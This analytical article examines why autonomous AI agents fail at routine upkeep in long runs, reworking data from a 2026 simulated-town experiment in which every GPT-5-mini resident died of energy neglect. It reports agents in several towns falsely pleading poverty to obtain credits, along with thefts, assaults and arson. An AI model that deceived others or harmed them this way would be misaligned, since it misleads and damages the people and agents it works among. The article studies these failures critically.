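# How autonomous AI agents fail when left running for days, weeks or months

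## What a long-running agent is and what upkeep it needs

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads a description of its situation, calls a tool (to search the web, make a payment or edit a file, for example), reads the result and continues. Companies and researchers now leave such agents running for days, weeks or months to do office work, run small businesses or populate simulated towns. A long run is continuous or repeatedly resumed operation in which the state carries forward, so a task the agent leaves unfinished on Monday is still unfinished on Friday. Agents that do well on tasks of minutes or hours can fail in long runs, sometimes in very simple ways. In a 2026 experiment, ten agents in a simulated town all died within seven days because they did not keep their energy up, although every prompt included a warning about it.

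### One step of the loop

Engineers call that program the harness. It builds the text that the model reads, runs the tools, stores the memory and determines when to call the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change, and the user's request. It sends this to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This can repeat for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a message without a tool call and control goes back to the user.

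In a long run there may be no user at the keyboard, so the harness has to start the next round itself. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for simulated towns and prints the template its harness uses to build a new prompt each turn. The template has slots for the time and weather, the other residents and their locations, the agent's role, relationships and stored memories, summaries of earlier experience, the number of unread messages, and a list of needs, each with a percentage. The agent can act only through tool calls, and the harness discards any closing text. The AI Village, a public project in which agents built on different companies' models work on shared goals, runs on a similar loop. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that an agent there takes one action at a time and after 40 actions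 has to decide what to add to its memory file.

### What the model can act on

The model retains nothing between calls. Its weights do not change during the run, and Bolin explains that Codex resends the conversation with every request so that OpenAI's servers need not store it. At each step, the model can therefore act only on the text in the prompt. An expiry date in a file on disk does not affect the next action unless the harness or the agent adds it to the prompt.

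The model's context window limits how much of that text it can use. The window is the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in one call, input and output together. In a test described in *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a guide for developers on Anthropic's platform, an agent read eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each. By the fifth call its context had reached 335,279 tokens, 96.3% of them file contents. With a 200,000-token window, the same run would have stopped after the third call. A model with a million-token window finished the run, but the more tokens a window holds, the less accurately the model recalls any one of them, a problem developers call context rot. A line about an expiring login can therefore have little effect on the agent's next action if 300,000 tokens of other material surround it.

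### Memory outside the window

Persistent memory means records outside the context window that the harness or the agent can bring back later. An event log is an automatic list of what happened. Self-written notes hold whatever the agent chose to store, in a diary, a to-do list or a memory file. Summaries, usually written by a model, condense older material. Emergence World uses all three. Its software automatically logs events and dialogue, the agent writes and reads its own diary, and every prompt includes summaries of past experiences and conversations.

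Storage is the easy part. The harder matter is who determines what comes back. A harness can insert certain records into every prompt, as Emergence World does with its summaries. It can also leave retrieval to the agent, which then has to call a search tool, and for that something already in the window has to point towards the search. Or it can apply a formula. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, did this for Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents at Stanford. Every record in an agent's log received a score,

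score = recency + importance + relevance,

with each term scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the harness put the highest-scoring records that fitted into the prompt. Recency falls by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the last retrieval, so that before scaling a record keeps about 43% of its value after an untouched week. Relevance measures how close the record's text is in meaning to the current situation. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the record is new, and the instructions for that rating give brushing teeth and making the bed as examples of a 1. Cleaning a room came out at 2, asking someone on a date at 8.

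This makes sense for a system meant to produce believable characters, but it suits upkeep poorly. A chore scores near the bottom on importance, so an agent will recall it only if it is recent or relevant enough. Smallville's agents also wrote higher-level reflections only when the importance scores of recent events added up to 150, and a day of chores adds little. Park and colleagues did not test upkeep, so this is only an inference from their formula.

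Compaction replaces older text with a shorter summary when the window nears its limit, so that the run can continue. Codex does this automatically once the conversation passes a set number of tokens, and on Anthropic's service the default threshold is 150,000 tokens. The guide by He calls compaction "lossy by design". Each summary covers the whole transcript, including earlier summaries, so a detail from the first week is lost if any later summary omits it. A gentler method, tool-result clearing, deletes the bulky output of old tool calls but keeps a record of the calls, and the agent can run the tool again if it needs the data.

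In Kozobarich's account of the AI Village, summaries tend to keep conclusions and drop the doubts and reasoning around them. Sometimes the agent simply forgets what it has done and repeats work. A worse problem for upkeep is that a note saying a problem is solved, or that the agent has checked something, stays in the file when it is no longer true or never was. Nothing in the model's context window indicates that the note may be wrong. Writing more notes does not fix this by itself, because the Village's agents write many handoff notes, onboarding guides and lists of lessons, then fail to go back to them.

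Harnesses also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers added context resets to the harness. The post warns that the assumptions about a model's weaknesses behind such workarounds can stop being true as models improve. A failure seen in a long run with one model and harness may therefore not occur with a different combination.

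### Upkeep tasks

An upkeep task is a simple action that an agent must repeat to keep itself or its project going, such as recharging, restocking or paying a fee. It produces no visible progress, and skipping it does harm only after a delay.

An assistant might spend two months compiling a report from a paid archive whose login lasts seven days. It can renew the login with one tool call, which adds nothing to the report. If it skips the renewal on Friday, downloads may keep working all weekend, and the first error appears on Monday. If the archive lets only logged-in users renew, the project then waits until a person intervenes.

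Completing a recurring task once is little evidence that an agent will keep completing it. Suppose the assistant has a 95% chance of carrying out each renewal, independently of the others. The chance that it never misses one in eight weekly renewals is 0.95^8, or about 66%. For a daily task over 60 days, the chance is about 5%. Assuming independence is also generous, because an agent that has stopped checking its calendar will probably miss the next date as well.

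An agent that can write the report can certainly renew a login, so failing to renew it is little evidence of a lack of skill. Renewing the login produces no visible progress, so the agent is more likely to neglect it in favor of work whose output fills the context window. The consequence is also delayed, so the most useful signal, an error message, enters the window only after the login has lapsed, when it is too late to prevent the failure.

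### Four ways upkeep can fail

The agent may lack the information. Compaction may have dropped the expiry date, or the agent may have a false record instead of the true one. *Project Sid* (2024), a technical report from the company Altera on large groups of agents in the video game Minecraft, gives a hypothetical example of a false record. Someone asks a villager agent what it is eating, and it answers "a bagel", though it is eating nothing. The answer goes into its later prompts, and the agent no longer looks for food. Altera does not report how often such errors occurred.

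An agent may have information and not act on it. In Smallville, one agent invited twelve others to a Valentine's Day party, and five came. When Park and colleagues interviewed the seven who stayed away, three cited a conflict, while four expressed interest in the party but had made no plan to go. Those four may have known about the party and not acted on it, but the interviews can't confirm this. Asking about the party brings the invitation back into the context window, so the answers don't show whether it was there when the agents planned their day. Only the prompts from that planning step would show this.

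The agent may try to renew and fail. The archive may decline the payment card, or the renewal may depend on a gated tool, which works only under some condition, such as the agent being in a certain place. In Emergence World, the research tools work only at the public library, and the software rejects calls from anywhere else, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

The agent may also depend on others who do not act. The archive may require a manager's approval for each renewal, and the manager, human or machine, may never give it. *Project Sid* describes a small example with two agents. Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Abby's chat module replies "Sure thing!" while her action module sends her off exploring, and Bob might then try to mine with a pickaxe he does not have.

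These failures need different remedies. A reminder in every prompt gives the agent information it lacked, but it doesn't fix a declined card. One kind of failure can also lead to the other. An assistant that ignores its renewals for two weeks may find the account closed, and then try repeatedly to renew without success. Someone who read only the end of that log would diagnose a technical fault, so it is better to look at the first missed renewal.

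### Why short tests seldom contain upkeep

A short benchmark is a set of separate tasks, each with a starting state and a check for success. The harness resets everything before each task, lets the agent work for minutes or hours, and scores the result. SWE-bench, for instance, gives the agent a bug in a real software project and runs tests on the fix. Akkil and colleagues compare such evaluations, including WebArena, GAIA and OSWorld, to exams. They are promoting their own platform, but the comparison is fair. These benchmarks barely test upkeep, because hardly anything deteriorates in an hour. The reset also erases the effects of anything the agent neglected in the previous task, and the check covers only the finished work, so the agent gains nothing by tending to anything else. Time horizons have the same limit. They measure the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate,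 based on how long the task would take a skilled human. A designer could test upkeep in a short benchmark by making things expire sooner, for example with a login that lapses every ten minutes.

Simulated towns do something similar, since their days can pass faster than real ones, but the early simulations were brief. Smallville's 25 agents ran for two days of game time, which took several real days and cost thousands of dollars. Altera's *Project Sid* ran societies of 50 agents for a little over four hours, or 12 days in the game, and put 500 agents into a larger simulation. Both teams mainly studied social behaviour such as friendships, professions and the spread of news or religion. *Project Sid* lists the lack of robust innate drives, such as survival, among its agents' limits.

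## The simulated town whose ten residents ran out of energy

Emergence AI, a startup that builds AI systems for businesses, ran five simulated towns in the spring of 2026. Each town had ten residents and was planned to run for 15 days. The towns differed only in the language model that controlled the residents. In the town that used GPT-5-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model, all ten residents died within seven days because they ran out of energy. To recharge, a resident had to go home, make one tool call and spend some of the local currency. The town had almost no crime, and nobody voted to remove anyone.

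Akkil and colleagues covered the deaths in half a sentence of the company's May 2026 blog post. Their paper has more on this town, much of it in the appendices, which include the prompt template, a list of tools and the town's constitution. From these, we can work out what a resident had to do to stay alive and most of the information it had about how to do so.

### The town and its residents

The town has more than 40 places, including a town hall, a public library, homes, shops and a police station. Its clock and weather follow New York City's, and the residents can read the news and search the internet. Each resident has a name, a profession and a role description that ends with a "north star" to strive for. Horizon, the world explorer, visits places, tries everything there and publishes what it finds. Flora, the resource strategist, tracks who has money and lobbies for taxes and bounties.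 Kade, the risk researcher, wagers its resources on uncertain outcomes and reports the results. The other seven are a scientist, a behaviour analyst, an intelligence specialist, an innovation leader, a conflict mediator, a capability architect and a community anchor. None of the ten descriptions mentions energy or staying alive, and Kade's encourages it to gamble with the currency it needs to recharge.

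The town as a whole had no goal. Every resident had to earn its energy by acting, and Akkil and colleagues expected everything else in the town to follow from that scarcity.

The town has more than 120 tools in three layers. About 30 core tools are always available, for walking somewhere, sending a message, storing a memory or adding to a to-do list. The harness offers another 40 or so when a resident's recent reasoning suggests a use for them, including hugging, punching and posting on the town billboard. Up to 50 more are available only if the resident is in the right place, has received an invitation or has a partner's consent. Akkil and colleagues wanted residents to discover tools as part of the task, so no resident can read the whole list on the first day. This matters for upkeep because the tool that restores energy works only at home.

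Besides the event log and the diary, each resident has a relationship file with a label, a level of trust and a history for each neighbour. A resident can also write core beliefs in its "soul", the prompt's term for text that the harness copies into every later prompt. On the first day, the memories were empty, the relationships were neutral, and each resident held three ComputeCredits, the town's currency.

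### How a resident stays alive

Each resident has four gauges that run from 0 to 100. Knowledge rises with research at the library, self-care with rest at home, and influence with accepted proposals, good blog posts or physical gestures. The fourth is energy, the only gauge that kills a resident when it reaches zero. A resident can also die if the others vote to remove it (Euronews, 2026).

Recharging is simple for anyone with money. The resident goes home, calls the recharge tool and pays in ComputeCredits, which takes two tool calls.

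Earning more credits takes much longer:

1. The resident produces something it can point to. The constitution accepts a blog post, a log of executed code, a data set or a change to a building. A blog post has to get past a reviewing agent that checks its quality, its length and whether it has an illustration.
2. When the next grant round comes, the resident pitches its achievement at a landmark named Victory Arch. A pitch without a link to the evidence earns nothing.
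3. The other residents vote on who deserves the grant. They may also vote for "none".
4. The winner goes home and recharges.

Residents can also get credits from each other, through gifts or theft. A thief takes everything the victim has, up to ten credits. Neither gifts nor theft add to the town's total, which started at 30 credits across the ten residents. The grants are the only way Akkil and colleagues describe to increase it.

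It would be useful to know how long the starting credits last. The paper gives no rate at which energy falls, no price for a recharge and no amount that a recharge restores, and in the printed prompt the number of days between grants is a blank for the harness to fill in. (The project's repository has separate documents on the economy and the turn loop, where such figures would belong.) What the paper does allow is a formula for a resident that earns nothing and spends its three credits on recharging:

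lifetime in days = (starting energy + 3 × energy restored per credit) / energy lost per day

Suppose residents start at 100% energy and one credit buys a full recharge. The price is a reasonable guess, because residents of the other towns who begged for credits to avoid shutdown asked for one at a time. A resident that never recharges and dies after seven days has then lost about 14% a day. A resident that spends all three credits, each time when its energy is almost gone, and still dies after seven days has lost about 57% a day. Death within a week could therefore mean either that residents never used the recharge tool or that they used it as often as they could afford and then failed to earn more credits.

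### What each prompt contained

The energy line in each prompt gave the current percentage and an urgency label, followed by the words "decays constantly; YOU WILL DIE if it reaches 0%". If any gauge fell critically low, the harness added an emergency block. A section on currency gave the resident's balance, explained that recharging costs credits, and described the grants and the status of the current round.

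The residents also had tools for remembering chores. They could keep a to-do list, check a calendar and set up a daily routine. The prompt recommended routines for automating regular actions in a single call. Going home to recharge would be an obvious routine, though Akkil and colleagues do not explain whether a routine can include both a walk and a purchase. A resident could also have added a line about recharging to its soul, and that line would have appeared in every later prompt, but the instructions reserved the soul for "existential truths" and asked residents to use it very rarely.

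So residents could always see the danger, but the instructions for avoiding it were less complete. The lines on knowledge, self-care and influence each explain how to raise the gauge, while the line on energy contains only the threat. The template mentions paying for a recharge later, under currency, but doesn't mention that recharging happens at home. A resident would have to learn that from the tool itself. The harness may list the recharge tool only for residents who are already at home, or it may list the tool everywhere and reject calls from elsewhere. In the first case, a resident who stayed out all day would never see the tool. The self-care line does send residents home, so one that followed it would at least be in the right building.

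The rules on earning have a similar gap. The prompt describes pitches about "recent achievements", but the requirement to link evidence is in Article 5 of the constitution, which residents can read at the town hall. The pitch tool has fields for a title and a description but no separate field for a link. A resident that had never read the constitution could submit a sensible pitch and earn nothing.

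How serious these gaps were depends partly on text the paper omits. Akkil and colleagues show where the emergency block appears but not its wording, which may well have been "go home and recharge". They also print the descriptions of only three tools, all for criminal acts.

Much of the rest of the template focuses on other activities. Its numbered list of civic duties covers the billboard, town hall proposals, scientific discovery and exploring the city, but not energy. It describes science as "the richest calling" and instructs residents to prefer acting to organising, which is sound advice for most purposes but does little to help them keep a schedule. A passage headed "bias toward action" adds that empty talk and passive observation make a resident lose energy faster. Near the end, a list of residents' ultimate goals puts "live" first, ahead of exploring, thriving and finding fulfilment.

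### Seven days

The town's recorded activity runs from 29 March to 4 April, and in that time the residents committed two crimes. Some residents submitted proposals to the town hall, but nobody voted on them, and the constitution gained no articles. Removing a resident requires a proposal with 70% approval, so with no votes cast, all ten must have died by running out of energy.

The residents had seen little of the town. Akkil and colleagues count a building as explored if at least three of the ten residents visited it, and by this measure the residents explored 23.5% of the buildings. That is probably four of 17, a total that fits the percentages for all five towns, but it could be eight of 34. At least three residents used each of 25 tools, or 21.4% of the 117 standard tools that are not criminal. That is fewer than the 30 or so core tools that every resident had from the start. The paper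 does not list the 25, so it is unclear whether the recharge tool is among them.

The residents published 12 posts in total, counting blogs and the billboard. They could also declare relationships with one another, such as collaborator, rival or best friend. If each declaration counts in one direction only, ten residents can make 90, and the town's score of 0.01 corresponds to one declaration.

The residents' early deaths explain only part of their limited exploration. The Grok town died out even sooner, after four days, and by then it had explored 64.7% of its buildings and 56.4% of the tools.

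Akkil and colleagues assign each town to one of five categories and, oddly, put the GPT-5-mini town under "dysfunction without governance". They define that category as having an "intact" population, but the table that gives the label also records that nobody in this town survived. Another category, collapse, covers any town where fewer than half of the starting residents are operational before the 15 days end, and this town clearly meets that condition. The definition of collapse adds that crime typically rises sharply beforehand, which may be why they chose the other label for a town with two crimes. But the label they chose presents a mass death from missed upkeep as a problem of town politics, and someone who saw only the label would assume the residents were alive but not voting.

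### How busy the residents were

If the residents hardly did anything all week, their failure to recharge needs no special explanation. Akkil and colleagues don't give the number of actions in this town, but they report that 0.4% were violations. They write that the counts in this part of their analysis cover only explicit violations, meaning successful uses of the criminal tools. The town had two crimes, so a rate of 0.4% implies about 500 actions. That is about 50 per resident over the week, or seven a day, which would mean the residents were nearly inactive.

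The numerator of the 0.4% rate may instead be 23, the number of possible violations that another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged in the GPT-5-mini town. The researchers had it read every logged action in all five towns, and it flagged failed attempts and mere mentions of a crime as well as crimes. That numerator would imply about 5,750 actions.

The log for all five towns contains 70,489 actions, and this total can be used to check both assumptions. The table estimates each town's actions under each assumption. The rates for the Grok and Gemini towns are 4.6% and 5.3%. For the Claude town, the paper reports 1,826 actions by one resident, Kade, and the table multiplies this by ten. The estimate for the mixed town is based on the action counts and rates of the models in it.

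| Town | Actions if the rate counts crimes | Actions if the rate counts flags |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 500 | 5,750 |
| Grok | 3,980 | 9,000 |
| Gemini | 12,890 | 19,210 |
| Claude | 18,260 | 18,260 |
| Mixed | 16,700 | 16,700 |
| Sum | 52,330 | 68,920 |
| Logged total | 70,489 | 70,489 |

The sum is within about 2% of the logged total if it uses the flags, but a quarter short if it uses the crimes. The Claude row is the weak point, because the crimes would fit as well if the average resident there acted twice as often as Kade. Still, the higher figure looks more likely, despite the paper's description of its counts. It implies that each resident of the GPT-5-mini town took about 82 actions a day over seven days, compared with about 122 a day for Kade, who took 1,826 actions over 15 days in the Claude town.

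However, an action can be very small. Residents had to end each turn with a tool call that set their mood, and one available tool, "ignore", does nothing. A resident that only woke up, looked around and chose a mood would still produce many log entries. The estimate therefore suggests that the town did not stand still, but it does not show how much of the activity had a purpose.

### Whether the residents forgot

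Several journalists wrote that the residents forgot to look after themselves. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, reported for Fortune that the agents "forgot to prioritize their own survival". Riethmüller, in *Research simulation*, wrote for the German technology site heise that they had apparently forgotten the need to eat and drink. Akkil and colleagues wrote more cautiously in their blog post that the agents "failed to take actions related to survival". Euronews used that wording, and DigiconAsia attributed the deaths to inaction on essential needs.

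Riethmüller's article is light-hearted and unreliable on details. Contrary to the article, the prompt has no gauge for food or drink. The article also credits the town with two laws, but the paper describes no votes and no new constitutional articles.

An agent forgets something when the information drops out of its context window and nothing brings it back. The residents could not have forgotten the danger in this way, because the harness inserted the energy gauge and the warning each turn, along with the fact that recharging costs credits. None of this depended on the diary, a summary or a search of old memories. A resident might have used the recharge tool once and later forgotten where it worked, since the template does not contain the location, but the paper offers no evidence for or against this.

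Angelo may instead have meant by "forgot to prioritize" that the residents had the warning in front of them and put other things first, which is a claim about their choices rather than their memory. This is plausible, but supporting it would require finding turns in which a resident had low energy, enough credits and a way home, and did something else.

The developers' phrase is also ambiguous. Literally, it means that the residents never recharged or pitched, but it could also mean that they did so too rarely or without success. The paper by Akkil and colleagues instead describes residents that "act but do not coordinate". That description places the problem in how the residents worked together, but a resident with three credits can go home and recharge without any coordination, although one with no credits needs a lot of it.

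### What the logs would have to contain

The residents may have run out of energy because they were idle, talked when they should have acted, misunderstood how to recharge, or could not earn, since nobody voted for anyone's pitch.

Idleness looks less likely if the town took several thousand actions, for the reasons above.

Under the rules, empty talk speeds up the loss of energy, so the residents may have died because they talked instead of acting. The published figures neither confirm nor rule out this explanation. The residents made twelve posts and declared one relationship, which does not suggest a sociable town, but Akkil and colleagues do not report the number of conversations and private messages, where the talk would have taken place.

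All ten residents of the Claude town and all ten of the Gemini town survived the 15 days with the same instructions, so the instructions were good enough for some models. The gaps in the prompt could still have led GPT-5-mini to misunderstand it.

Akkil and colleagues report that the town cast no votes, but they count only votes on town hall proposals. Votes on grant pitches go through a separate tool, and the paper gives no figure for them. They also calculate their two economic measures, inequality and the flow of gifts between residents, only for towns where somebody survived, which excludes this one. Residents who ignored every proposal may well have ignored the pitches too. If so, the town had only its original 30 credits, and even a resident who did everything right depended for survival on neighbours who did not act. But this is a guess based on a different kind of voting, and it assumes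 that there were pitches to vote on.

These explanations lead to different expectations about the same few records:

| Explanation | Recharging | Credits at death | Grant pitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idleness | Hardly any attempts | Left over | Hardly any |
| Talk in place of action | Hardly any attempts, many conversations | Left over | Few |
| Misunderstood how to recharge | Calls from the wrong place, or none | Left over | Possible |
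| No votes for grants | Regular until the money ran out | None | Submitted, without votes |

The balance at death is the most informative of these. A resident that died with three credits had never paid for a recharge, unless a gift or theft had restored its balance, and its neighbours' votes played no part in its death. Residents that died with none had probably spent their credits, though Kade may have lost its credits in a wager.

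The dates of the individual deaths would also help, but the paper doesn't give them. All ten residents began with the same resources and lost energy constantly, so if none had recharged, they should have died at roughly the same time, with some variation for passivity. Deaths spread over several days would suggest that some had recharged. The classifier's daily totals show only that at least one resident was still active on 4 April, the date of the last flag.

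The paper does not break this town's 23 flags down by type. They must all concern violence, theft or arson, because none was for deception and the classifier found no hoarding in any of the five towns. Only two correspond to completed crimes, and the rest were failed attempts, threats or passing mentions. If several were attempted thefts, some residents were trying to get credits, which hardly fits the idea that they ignored their survival, but threats and punches would have little bearing on upkeep.

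Emergence AI recorded all of this. According to Akkil and colleagues, the platform stores every tool call with its context, a ledger records the time of every transfer, theft and reward, and each response from the recharge tool includes the resident's balance. They write that they are releasing the logs, but in June 2026 the front page of their repository still listed the tool-call data for all five towns as "Coming Soon".

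## What the other four towns show about the cause

All ten residents survived in the towns that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, although the Gemini residents committed 683 crimes. In the town that ran on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, nobody was left after about four days. The fifth town mixed these three models with GPT-5-mini, and three of its ten residents survived. Since only the models differed, comparing the towns may help explain why the GPT-5-mini residents let their energy run out.

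Akkil and colleagues report these figures, among others:

| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | New constitutional articles | Buildings explored | Credits given away, per resident per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 32 | 88.2% | 0.81 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 12 | 94.1% | 1.40 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | 100% | 4.44 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 23.5% | not calculated |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 0 | 64.7% | not calculated |

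### What the survivors had in common

A resident had to recharge at least twice to live for 15 days, because nobody in the GPT-5-mini town lasted more than seven days and a full gauge therefore cannot last longer than that. If a full gauge lasts only four days, as the Grok town suggests, it would take three recharges. The prompt and the recharge tool therefore worked well enough for twenty residents to recharge repeatedly. This assumes that every town lost energy at the same rate. Residents could vote to change some simulation settings, and Akkil and colleagues do not list every change each town passed, so a town could conceivably have slowed its own energy loss.

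Little else seems to separate the two surviving towns from the rest. The Gemini residents survived despite constantly breaking the rules. The Claude residents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals and approved nearly everything, but the mixed town voted even more and lost seven residents. The mixed town also explored the most buildings and gave away the most credits. Roles do not explain the pattern either. Kade, the gambling risk researcher, survived in the Claude, Gemini and mixed towns and died in the other two.

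The simplest explanation is that residents of the surviving towns went home on time and had the money to pay. Testing this would require the number of recharges and grants in each town, which Akkil and colleagues don't publish.

### Whether the Grok residents killed each other

Many readers will know this experiment as a story about murder. The Independent reported in a headline that Grok had "destroyed the world after just four days". The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Un experiment șocant arată cum agenții AI se îndrăgostesc* lists more than 100 assaults and six arsons and describes a spiral into violence and collapse. Another Romanian outlet, Ziare.com, claims in the headline of *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual* that the models slaughtered each other.

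Under the rules, a resident can die only by running out of energy or by a vote. Akkil and colleagues do not list the deaths, so the cause of each one cannot be checked. But removing ten residents by vote would have taken ten successful proposals, and the Grok town's residents made only a few proposals on any subject. Most, and perhaps all, of them must have run out of energy.

Violence could still have contributed. Theft can leave a resident unable to pay for a recharge. A burning building stays closed for four hours, and a resident cannot recharge while its home is closed. According to the tool list, a punch "damages" its target, but Akkil and colleagues do not say whether the damage lowers energy.

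The Gemini town is the best check on how much this matters. It averaged about 46 crimes a day over 15 days, and the Grok town averaged about the same over four. The averages don't show that the Grok residents were more violent early on, when nobody had had much time to earn credits. Single days can only be compared using the classifier's broader flags, which number 100 on the Grok town's worst day. The Gemini town exceeded that on four days, all in the second half of the run, and nobody died.

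Kade also survived to the end in the mixed town, although a neighbour, Flora, had burned down its home twice by day 10. Theft alone can't explain a whole town's extinction, because whoever held the stolen money in the Grok town could have spent it on energy.

So the popular account is wrong about the cause of death, although the fighting may well have hastened the deaths. The fighting probably also took up turns that residents could have used to walk home.

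### Who died in the mixed town

The mixed town had two residents on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini. Both residents on Claude, Kade and Lovely, survived. Seven of the other eight died, and Akkil and colleagues do not name the one who survived.

One of the seven, a Gemini resident named Mira, died by a vote rather than by running out of energy. Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal and described this in its diary as the only act left to it "that preserves coherence". 虎嗅网's *AI社会实验* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, places the episode in the mixed town. The Ziare.com article places it in the Gemini town, which cannot be right, since nobody died there. No cause has been published for the other six deaths. Lovely built a five-column monument to dead residents, which suggests that they died at different times and that some had recharged for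 a while before dying.

Akkil and colleagues suggest in their blog post that mixing models may partly restrain runaway escalation, but fewer residents survived in the mixed town than the results from the other towns would suggest. If each resident had fared as its model did in its own town, the two Claude and three Gemini residents would have lived and the other five would have died. Only three survived. At least two of the three Gemini residents died in the mixed town, although all ten residents of the Gemini town lived, so a model's survival in one town does not reliably predict its survival in another. With only two or three residents per model, chance could also account for much of this.

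The survivors differed greatly in how many actions they took. Akkil and colleagues give each resident's violations and its rate of violations per action, and dividing the first by the second gives a rough number of actions. Kade and Lovely each took more than 4,000. Mira took about 3,300, and no other resident took more than about 2,000, so the third survivor took at most about half as many as Kade. A resident can survive without doing much, as long as it recharges.

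The mixed town's survivors also tried to replace the dead. They passed a proposal to create a new resident called Lux, and the town hall marked it as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors still prepared for the arrival for several days. They adopted a welcome protocol, and Kade and Lovely published a letter to the newcomer. The template for each prompt includes a list of the town's residents, so the survivors probably had evidence each turn that Lux did not exist. Claude's residents were good at staying alive, but they could still act on a false record.

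### A resident with 15 credits that did not recharge

The most direct evidence of neglect comes from the Grok town's Mira, a separate agent with the same name and role as the Mira in the mixed town. It broadcast that its energy was at 0%, that it was dying and that it needed one credit. It had about 15 credits at the time, five times its starting amount and half of the whole town's starting money, but it never recharged.

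Akkil and colleagues found this by checking claims of poverty against the credit ledger and the balances that the software reports after each theft or recharge. Mira never recharged, so the figure of 15 probably comes from a theft, perhaps one that Mira committed. The researchers ruled out the possibility that Mira had been reading an old balance, because Mira kept repeating the claim for long enough that its prompt must have been updated.

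Mira had enough money, so it did not depend on its neighbours' votes or gifts. It also had information about the danger and its balance. The two main remaining explanations are that Mira disregarded a need it could have met, or that it did not understand how to meet it. The prompt did not say where to recharge, so a resident that never looked for the place might go on collecting credits until it died.

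The plea may also have been a swindle, made when Mira had plenty of energy. Akkil and colleagues classify it as deception and do not report Mira's actual energy level. But Mira would have needed energy to survive even if it was lying, and it died with the rest of its town within about four days without having spent any credits on recharging.

It is odd for a resident to announce that it is at 0%, since the prompt warns that it will die at that point. *What No Benchmark Can Measure*, a blog post by a company that sells AI assessments, claims that residents die only after more than 48 hours without energy. If so, Mira had two days in which a single trip home would have saved it. However, the post is unreliable, because it also describes warning signs "weeks before population reached zero" in towns that lasted a week or less.

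It is unclear how far Mira's case applies to anyone else, because Akkil and colleagues present it as one example from the Grok town and do not describe how the other nine residents handled their money. It also cannot establish what happened in the GPT-5-mini town, which ran on a different model. The case does show that an agent can fail at upkeep even when it has the warning and the means to act on it.

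### Pleas for help in the Claude town

Residents of the Claude town sent similar messages. In a typical one, the sender claimed to have a balance of zero, warned of an imminent shutdown and asked for one credit, although the ledger showed that the sender had credits to spend. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such false claims in this town, more than in any other. The mixed town had seven, the Grok town four and the Gemini town three.

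The count overstates the problem, because a resident that sent the same plea to five neighbours produced five claims. All 29 deception flags in the Claude town, including 11 from experiments in which residents openly planned to spread false statements, came from about six episodes. Still, nobody in this town died, so these residents were in no danger they could not handle. They may have pleaded only because asking for a credit takes one message and earning one takes far longer.

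An agent's credit balance and the time of its last recharge are much better evidence that it is in danger than its pleas for help. Mira's message in the Grok town was almost the same as the messages in the Claude town, but Mira died and the Claude residents lived. The GPT-5-mini residents all died without making any false pleas, though they may have made true ones, which the audit was not designed to count. An operator who waited for an agent to ask for help would have got false alarms in the Claude town and possibly no alarm in the GPT-5-mini town. The residents themselves had some of the better evidence, since every prompt showed roughly how many credits each neighbour had.

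### How much five runs can support

Each row of the table describes one run. Akkil and colleagues ran every configuration several times and write that the results were qualitatively similar, though the numbers differed. This makes it less likely that the two extinctions happened by chance, but they do not say how many repeats they ran or how many residents survived in each.

When studying survival, it is safer to treat the five towns as five observations than to treat their fifty residents as fifty, because residents of the same town may influence one another. In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Akkil says that a resident who receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way. If so, one resident's bad habit could spread to the whole town.

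The researchers chose cheaper variants of the models because the runs were long and expensive. The Grok variant was a non-reasoning model, which does not work through a problem in writing before it acts. That might matter for a chore that requires connecting a low gauge, a credit balance and a place on the map. But Grok differs from the other models in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

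All the towns had the same prompt, memory system and tools, so the experiment shows that changing the model changed which agents survived. It cannot show whether the GPT-5-mini agents would have survived if the energy line had included "go home and recharge", or if the recharge tool had worked everywhere. Rerunning the same town with that phrase added would be a cheap way to test the first possibility.

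Some of the crime figures are also inconsistent. The reported total for the mixed town is 352, but a breakdown by resident adds up to 237. One passage attributes 56 arsons to Flora, while the breakdown lists 28. Akkil and colleagues do not explain either discrepancy.

This affects one of their main claims, that agents take on the norms of those around them, which they call normative drift. They report that Gemini residents had a lower violation rate in the mixed town (4.2%) than in their own (5.3%). If the second figure counts all flagged actions, as the estimates of the towns' activity suggested, it isn't comparable with the first, which counts only completed violations. Counting only those would put the Gemini town at about 3.6%, below the mixed town's rate. Kade's three violations in the mixed town, a threat and two thefts, all came after Flora burned Kade's home, and retaliation explains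 them at least as well as a change of norms. None of these problems affects the survival counts.

Published criticism has come mainly from commentators. AI Governance Lead, a Substack newsletter, objected that the simulation had engineered tools and incentives, only ten agents per town and no independent audit. Pajiba's *In an AI simulation cage match can there be a winner* noted that the study had not been peer-reviewed. Akkil and colleagues concede part of this in their paper, where they make no statistical claims about which model is better and no causal claims about the models. They defend the criminal tools as a way to create "genuine moral dilemmas". They respond to the objection about auditing by promising to release the logs.

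### Whether stricter software would have saved anyone

Emergence AI concludes from the experiment that future autonomous systems need "formally verified safety architectures". In such a system, a checker sits between the model and its tools and blocks any tool call that does not meet certain conditions, whatever the model has written. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the checker works as specified.

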